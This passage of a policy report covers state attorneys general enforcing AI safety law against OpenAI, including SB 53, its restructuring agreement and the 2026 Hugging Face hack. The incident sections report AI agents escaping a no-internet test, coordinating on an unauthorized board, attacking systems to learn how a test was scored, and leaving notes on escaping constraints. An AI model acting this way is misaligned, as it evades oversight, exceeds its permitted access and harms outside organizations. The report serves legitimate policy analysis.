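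Similarly, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, five months after SB 53 took effect, and called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53.

The two documents describe dangerous hacking abilities in almost the same words but attach different consequences to them. The top level in both covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer document has no such rule. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI judges what is acceptable. The company also "may" seek input from outside experts,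 a promise that would be very hard to break.

But the same arrangement makes violations easier to prove. In a nuisance case, the state has to persuade a judge that a company's conduct is unreasonably dangerous, which invites a long dispute between experts. Under SB 53, the state can compare the company's conduct with what it promised. If a framework promises a safety test before each release and the records show a release without one, the court doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model was.

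Moving a promise into a voluntary document doesn't put it entirely beyond the attorney general's reach, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed its Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could sue over the claim, although the company could plead good faith.

Enforcement could make companies' promises vaguer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic had adopted that policy voluntarily, and the pressure came from the prospect of a costly slowdown. A legal penalty would add to that pressure and give every company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in its policy.

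Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, sees the law's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher partly agrees but wants an independent body to write the standards. Companies do not write the accounting rules their auditors apply, and she sees no reason to treat AI safety differently.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, included an audit requirement in an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicts the requirement could return under the next governor.

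### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

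The Preparedness Framework lists several safeguards for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. One guards against misalignment, meaning a model that works against what its developers intended, and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model that is good at hacking and runs throughout OpenAI's own systems might switch off the monitoring or sabotage research.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 because the misalignment safeguards were not in place when the model launched, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). The disputed requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, not its sale to customers. OpenAI does seem to have used the model extensively internally, because it described a monitoring system that covered all of its staff's Codex usage on standard software.

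The dispute is over whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for a model without long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The framework lists the risks of each capability in one column of a table and the required safeguards in the next. The risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the misalignment entry in the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI says the condition applies to the safeguards too, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning explicit in later versions.

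The text favours the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the dispute, says that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

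OpenAI has a better argument based on the safeguard's purpose. The table gives the combination of hacking skill and autonomy as the reason for worry, so requiring the safeguard only when both are present would make some sense. Elsewhere, the framework also links a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's reading, it needed to know that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that those tests and the judgement of internal experts had shown no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before release.

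If the safeguards were required, the state would have a good claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, because OpenAI came close to conceding the facts. It acknowledged that its internal monitoring ran after the fact and could not prevent harm as an adequate safeguards report would require. A claim that OpenAI misled the public would be much weaker, since the company disclosed its interpretation and the shortcomings of its monitoring on launch day.

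OpenAI did not publish the document it now names as its SB 53 framework until late May. In February, both sides argued about the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's reported defence concerned what that document meant, not whether it had legal force. A judge would still first have to decide whether it was the framework OpenAI had adopted under the law at the time.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It would probably have said much the same whether or not it was investigating. Nolan suggested that the case might become the first test of the law, with penalties in the millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of the breach. SB 53 mentions only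 severity, so the state would have to persuade a court to consider duration.

### After February

Another case from the same month raises a question under SB 53, though Gallagher does not call it a violation. On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing risk evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

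Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If she is right, Google arguably owed the public a transparency report on 12 February and published it seven days late. Outside watchdogs can't settle this because the answer depends on Google's internal records, which a subpoena could obtain.

The July hack reopened the argument about OpenAI, whose agents had reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI argued in February that the safeguards became necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and a model that hacks another company over several days seems to have both.

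Calvin and Johnston also argued that the models had reached the top level of the Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level, but promised a review with external advisers and a technical report.

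The evidence from July was far stronger than the evidence from February, but the case under SB 53 was in one respect weaker. By July, OpenAI had named a newer document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the framework that the law enforces, and the newer document doesn't contain the promise to halt development. Nolan accordingly described the Preparedness Framework in July as a voluntary commitment. The state could still argue that OpenAI had fallen short of the newer document's general promises or had misled the public about its safeguards, but neither argument would be as simple as enforcing the promise to halt.

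Attorney General Bonta has tried to build the staff for cases like these. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports his plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. In February 2026 he told Reuters about a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, and his office told OpenAI that it was still monitoring how the company kept its products safe. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report of the interview, gives his examples of unacceptable conduct as chatbots having sexual conversations with minors or giving them instructions for suicide. He also said of xAI that a company is not forgiven just because it stops doing something wrong. That view would allow a penalty under SB 53 for a lapse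 the developer had already corrected.

His lawsuit in November concerned OpenAI's development practices but relied mainly on public nuisance and deception claims. This may be partly because SB 53 provides only for a capped fine, which is little help to a state that wants a court to change how a company contains its agents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it cannot yet be enforced. Like SB 53, it requires frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher criticizes both laws for leaving it to the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check them.

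Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An attorney general could learn from an auditor's findings that a company had departed from its framework, without an employee having to risk her job. But an audit is easy to pass if the framework demands little. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

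OpenAI has proposed to write all three laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress would then decide whether state attorneys general kept any role.

Complying with SB 53 does not protect a developer from lawsuits under other laws. The act adds to existing duties and preserves existing remedies, so a company that followed its framework perfectly could still face a nuisance or consumer protection case. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least about as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would be violating SB 53, and California's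 attorney general could seek a penalty.

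## What did the California and Delaware attorneys general obtain over OpenAI's governance?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring. In return, OpenAI promised that its nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, that a nonprofit committee could stop the release of a model, and that directors would ignore profit when deciding safety questions. The attorneys general negotiated these terms themselves, whereas under SB 53 each developer writes the safety promises that the state can enforce. Both offices have investigated OpenAI since its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but as of early December neither appears to have publicly accused the company of breaking the terms.

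### Why charity law reached a frontier developer

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns.

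That control and those profit rights belonged to a charity. In a petition to Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaking charity, argued that California law dedicates everything a charity owns to its charitable purpose. If OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its rights for too little, the public would lose something very valuable.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had the authority to step in. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records OpenAI's agreement with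 Attorney General Bonta, cites this supervisory authority.

A company that was never a charity, such as Google, would not have faced this kind of review. The terms are therefore a poor model for dealing with most frontier developers, even if they work well on OpenAI.

### From the first plan to the agreement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it seems to have started some months before hers.

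OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hold a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion and do charitable work in health care, education and science, with no role in AI safety. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal advocates and academics, concluded that the plan would have removed nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and not public benefit corporations (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

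Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, was meanwhile suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and had named Bonta in his complaint. Bonta asked the federal judge to dismiss him from the case, arguing that the Eleventh Amendment, which limits federal lawsuits against states, left the court without jurisdiction over him and that Musk had stated no valid claim against him (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). Distancing himself from the case probably served Bonta well. A jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and by then California had an agreement that did not depend on whether he had sued in time.

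In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan after talks with both offices and with nonprofit groups, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Under the new plan, the nonprofit would keep control of the public benefit corporation. Jennings's office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

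OpenAI did not concede the legal argument, though. In a letter that month, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that many of the petition's claims "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It also reserved its arguments about the scope of his authority and whether Delaware or California law applied. In Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the journalist who obtained the letter concluded that OpenAI most feared anything that slowed its fundraising. If so, a long review could pressure OpenAI into concessions even if the attorneys general were unsure of winning in court. That July, in *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*, Aguilar and Bracy (2025), two leaders of groups campaigning against the restructuring, urged Bonta not to stop.

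In their September 2025 letter about chatbots and children, the attorneys general reminded OpenAI's board that the restructuring "is subject to review" (Kelley Drye). They called the recent deaths of young users "unacceptable" (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, replied that the company was "fully committed" to addressing their concerns.

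The final memorandum has only one sentence on the subject, which states that OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The sentence sets no standard or deadline, and "continue" implies that the company was already doing enough. OpenAI may have changed its product because of the September letter, but Bonta could not easily enforce that change under the memorandum.

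Bonta's office signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. She had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the deal.

### What directors must weigh

When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For example, if delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales but leave time to fix a flaw that helps people build weapons, the directors may not count the lost sales against the delay.

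The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is more than a promise to the two offices. But it covers only safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions those are. On other matters, such as lobbying or prices, directors may balance the mission against profit, as in any public benefit corporation. Even on safety and security, a director could argue that revenue serves the mission because OpenAI needs money to build AGI safely, which would bring commercial considerations back into the decision.

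### What the safety committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and to send Bonta a copy. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

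Outsiders can't tell exactly how far the committee's powers go, because the memorandum relies on a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt a release, but it does not expressly allow it to halt a training run or an internal test. The committee probably has some power over those, because its oversight covers "model development". The question became important with the July 2026 hack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

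### Who chooses the directors

Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors.

The nonprofit has these rights because it holds a special class of shares, Class N. Its board can give up those shares, so the nonprofit keeps control only as long as its directors want to.

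### Notice, access and enforcement

The California memorandum gives the attorney general several ways to follow what the company does:

- Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
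- He may hire experts to review such a change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.
- The nonprofit must warn him before any material change to the safety committee's authority.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Delaware obtained mostly the same rights, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

None of these terms specifically requires OpenAI to report a safety incident. The company must provide "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings, and Bonta could argue that this covers an agent's escape. But OpenAI could wait for the next quarterly meeting and describe the escape only in general terms.

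If OpenAI breaks the California terms, Bonta can take it to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. This makes the argument about his authority that OpenAI reserved in May much less useful, at least in disputes over the memorandum. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. Jennings's position also depends on OpenAI meeting her conditions, and both offices reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

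The memorandum does not specify any fines. A judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach, which for a missed report would likely be an order to publish it. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and omitted no material facts. If the company had hidden something important, he could argue that his consent no longer held. Undoing the restructuring would still be very difficult once investors had put in billions of dollars relying on it.

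According to Not For Private Gain, an attorney general could also sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties to the mission by keeping company directors who undermine it, or by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Such a suit could cover conduct that the written terms don't mention, but the state would need evidence of the directors' reasons.

### What the campaigners wanted

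More than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed Not For Private Gain's open letter in April 2025. They asked both attorneys general to stop OpenAI from buying its way out of the nonprofit's control, as Fortune reported. They got part of what they wanted, and the campaign's own comparison, summarized here, shows how much.

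| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None | Appoints directors and oversees safety |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | The nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed terms |
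| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and possibly more shares later |

The campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission. Their biggest loss was probably the governance of AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit, which could in theory have chosen not to sell it.

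The nonprofit's financial stake may also conflict with its safety role. The nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the nonprofit favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

The campaigners did preserve an unusual promise from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from before the restructuring. In it, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Delaware's lawyers considered the Charter a key concession. But OpenAI left the promise out of the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain doubts that the promise legally binds the company unless it is included there.

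Other campaigners cared more about who would control OpenAI's charitable assets. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants an independent charity to hold them. The San Francisco Foundation argued that Bonta could require OpenAI to transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits. It cited the California Wellness Foundation as a precedent, saying that foundation exists because earlier attorneys general protected charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). The final terms leave the assets with OpenAI's own nonprofit.

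The consumer group Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to give up the charity's assets if it became a for-profit company (Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*). It later asked both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business (Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*). The attorneys general accepted a similar plan with a more valuable stake. Safety campaigners did better than those focused on the charity's assets, partly because a stronger safety committee cost OpenAI's investors much less than giving up the assets would have.

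### Were the terms strong enough?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The main reason to take him seriously is that, when OpenAI completed the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who voted for a launch at the company might then have to judge the same launch on behalf of humanity.

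The attorneys general anticipated this problem but imposed only light safeguards. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and within a year of the restructuring at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the company's board must be independent, but the board itself decides whether outside interests compromise a director's judgement. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the nonprofit's independence and got no response (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)).

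Jennings defended the deal as the product of "a long and intensive negotiation" that put safety and security first. Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and would keep the company in California (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

The attorneys general can better defend the outcome by comparing it with the alternatives. Under the December 2024 plan, they would have had almost no say over the business. A lawsuit to block the revised plan might have failed, and OpenAI was ready to contest California's authority. Even Not For Private Gain thinks the attorneys general may end up supervising OpenAI more closely than before, because the company now has to meet them regularly and comply with specific terms. Previously they had wide powers but no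 regular process for using them.

The value of the terms depends on how the committee and the attorneys general use them. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if necessary.

### The committee's record

The first real evidence came from the Musk trial in May 2026, where Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more data had caused delays in many other cases. He also said nobody had pushed back. Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes its values is therefore now at least too strong, though Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

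Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A second report by the campaign, Not For Private Gain (2026), checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to California against public information. It found that by early September the nonprofit had no publicly known staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time.

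The report rated five commitments as met, eight as presumably met and one as partly met. It found three possible breaches: of the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, of the duty to give the nonprofit adequate resources, and of the requirement for an independent majority on the company's board. It could not judge one commitment, about board committees and conflict-of-interest policies. Two were not yet due: the first annual report and the appointment of a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but each sat on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards.

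The eight "presumed" ratings are perhaps the most telling, because nobody outside OpenAI and the two offices can confirm, for example, that the required meetings have taken place. The attorneys general are in a much better position to check, but have published very little about what they know.

### Conflicts of interest and the Cerebras contract

On 6 May 2026, during the Musk trial, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. The coalition said evidence from the trial showed that leaders judged the company's structure by what they stood to gain from it. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and an evaluation of whether the memorandum provided enough protection (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

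Later that month, the coalition wrote again about a contract under which OpenAI buys computing hardware from the chip company Cerebras Systems. Cerebras listed four people with ties to OpenAI as investors: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president; Adam D'Angelo, a director; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. It also asked him to make OpenAI produce documents and to reaffirm that the company's structure allowed adequate oversight.

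Owning shares in a supplier does not prove that anyone arranged a bad deal. The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers transactions in which a charity's directors have a personal financial interest. That section may not fit well, because the commercial company presumably buys the hardware and Delaware law governs the directors' duties. The memorandum offers a simpler basis for a challenge. It requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and if OpenAI had hidden the investments during the review, Bonta could question whether his consent still held.

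He does not appear to have announced an investigation into the contract. Other attorneys general took up the wider issue without using charity law. Ten of them, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it went public. They were concerned about Altman's reported conflicts of interest and the risk to state pension funds that would end up owning the shares (Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026)). This kind of investor protection might improve disclosure but does nothing directly for safety.

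### After the Hugging Face hack

The July hack seemed to be the kind of event the safety terms were meant for. Not For Private Gain argued that it raised doubts about whether OpenAI was putting the mission first. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious agent activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

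Those facts suggest carelessness, but they don't prove a breach of the memorandum. Its requirement to consider only the mission applies to directors and the safety committee, and employees seem to have made these decisions. The state would need to show that directors knew about the problem and took money into account, or that the committee neglected its oversight. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. It has said only that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the hack.

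Bonta's suit of 16 November rests on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), although it names the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant alongside the company. He filed it in the court that the memorandum designates for disputes. Choosing these grounds over the memorandum makes sense, because the Unfair Competition Law provides for penalties and the memorandum doesn't, and because he can prove that a company's practices were dangerous without proving what its directors were thinking. The memorandum doesn't bar the suit, since both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

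Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the hack, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. She had approved the restructuring about a year earlier. As the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, she is well placed to ask how the nonprofit responded. The committee's minutes from June and July would show whether it knew that agents were escaping and whether it tried to stop the tests.

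OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner, could give both offices another chance to bargain. If the sale would weaken the nonprofit's Class N rights or change who controls the company, Bonta would get 21 days' notice and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the sale. A sale that left those rights unchanged might not require notice to California.

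## How did attorneys general respond when AI agents escaped from tests in 2026?

Within eleven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, attorneys general from 38 states signed at least one of two letters about AI agents that escape from their developers. Alabama and California also opened investigations of OpenAI. At the end of September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval, in a case that was originally about children and a mass shooting.

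### The attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, after escaping from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to the FBI, and on 16 July made it public. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The company had been testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, presumably because leaving them on would have hidden what the models could do. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, who also got into four other online services.

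METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked, whereas early reports had said the agents were after the test's answers. The difference matters little for a state's case, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way.

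OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to press reports that attorneys general later relied on, an agent had once left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the attack showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" (Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

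Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also disclosed unsanctioned actions by its systems during cybersecurity tests. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating many cases of agents hacking into commercial and government systems, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Yet the state subpoenas and lawsuits that followed all seem to have targeted OpenAI.

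### Fifteen states write to OpenAI

On 3 August, two weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Iowa's Brenna Bird and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included records of any earlier break-in by its agents, the agents' notes to later versions of themselves, and any staff recommendation for better safeguards. If a lawsuit follows, the court could penalize a company that destroyed evidence after such a warning.

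They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activities. The demand covered more employees than SB 53, which mostly protects only safety staff, but the letter couldn't protect anyone by itself.

Their boldest request was that OpenAI "immediately cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to attempt complex hacking, until it showed that it could run them responsibly. A halt might not make anyone safer. Developers run such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI's own safety framework depends on the results. During a long halt, the company could release a model without knowing how well it hacks. The attorneys general did not ask it to hold back new models in the meantime, and did not explain how it could show that the tests were safe.

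Still, the 15 attorneys general acted quickly for offices that usually wait for complaints. They responded to press reports about harm to a company based in New York, which is not one of their states. They wrote of an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm" to their residents, which is close to what a judge looks for before granting an injunction.

Seven of the 15 sued OpenAI in October, but mainly over ChatGPT and its users. When Montana's Austin Knudsen sued, his main examples were allegations that ChatGPT had encouraged one minor to commit suicide and told another child to mix a deadly combination of drugs, according to Cat Country 102.9's *Montana The Latest State to Sue ChatGPT for Endangering Kids*.

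### Alabama's subpoena

On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who had signed the August letter, announced a subpoena to OpenAI that made the letter's requests binding. He called the escape an "AI lab leak" that showed that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical" (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The subpoena required OpenAI to produce its safety protocols and records of its models' behaviour, and to account for all the damage the hack had caused.

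Marshall's office described the attack as a "massive artificial intelligence data breach", but the subpoena did not rely on a data breach law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety* reports that the 17-page subpoena cites only the section of the Alabama code that gives the attorney general his investigative power under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Hugging Face was not a consumer whom OpenAI had deceived, so to win a case under that act, Alabama would probably have to show that OpenAI misled people in Alabama about how safely it developed its products. The state needs much less to investigate, so the law's poor fit may not matter unless Alabama sues.

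One of the 16 requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The list would give investigators witnesses who could explain what managers knew and when. It would also put the names of people who had spoken up privately into a government file, perhaps without their consent, which might make some employees hesitate to raise concerns. The August letter had asked OpenAI to protect these employees.

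OpenAI had until 14 September to answer the subpoena. On 16 September, Katherine Robertson, Marshall's chief counsel, said that her office had been in contact with the company but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Robertson had signed the subpoena and was then the Republican nominee to succeed Marshall. She was suspicious of technology executives who called for regulation. "In Alabama, we call that CYA," she said, using slang for protecting oneself from blame. She thought they either wanted a competitive advantage or had lost control of their systems.

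Robertson also argued that an attorney general's tools are "a lot more agile" than policymaking in Congress. Alabama did ask for information quickly, but the most detailed public accounts of the attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, which published them without needing a subpoena. By the end of November, other states had sued OpenAI, but Alabama had not.

### California's investigation

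In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, he served a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He also invited anyone who knew about similar incidents or risks to contact his office.

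Bonta said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, whether during testing or after release. His mention of testing matters because SB 53's transparency reports do not cover models that stay inside the company. If Bonta is right, a company is responsible for what its models do even if it never releases them.

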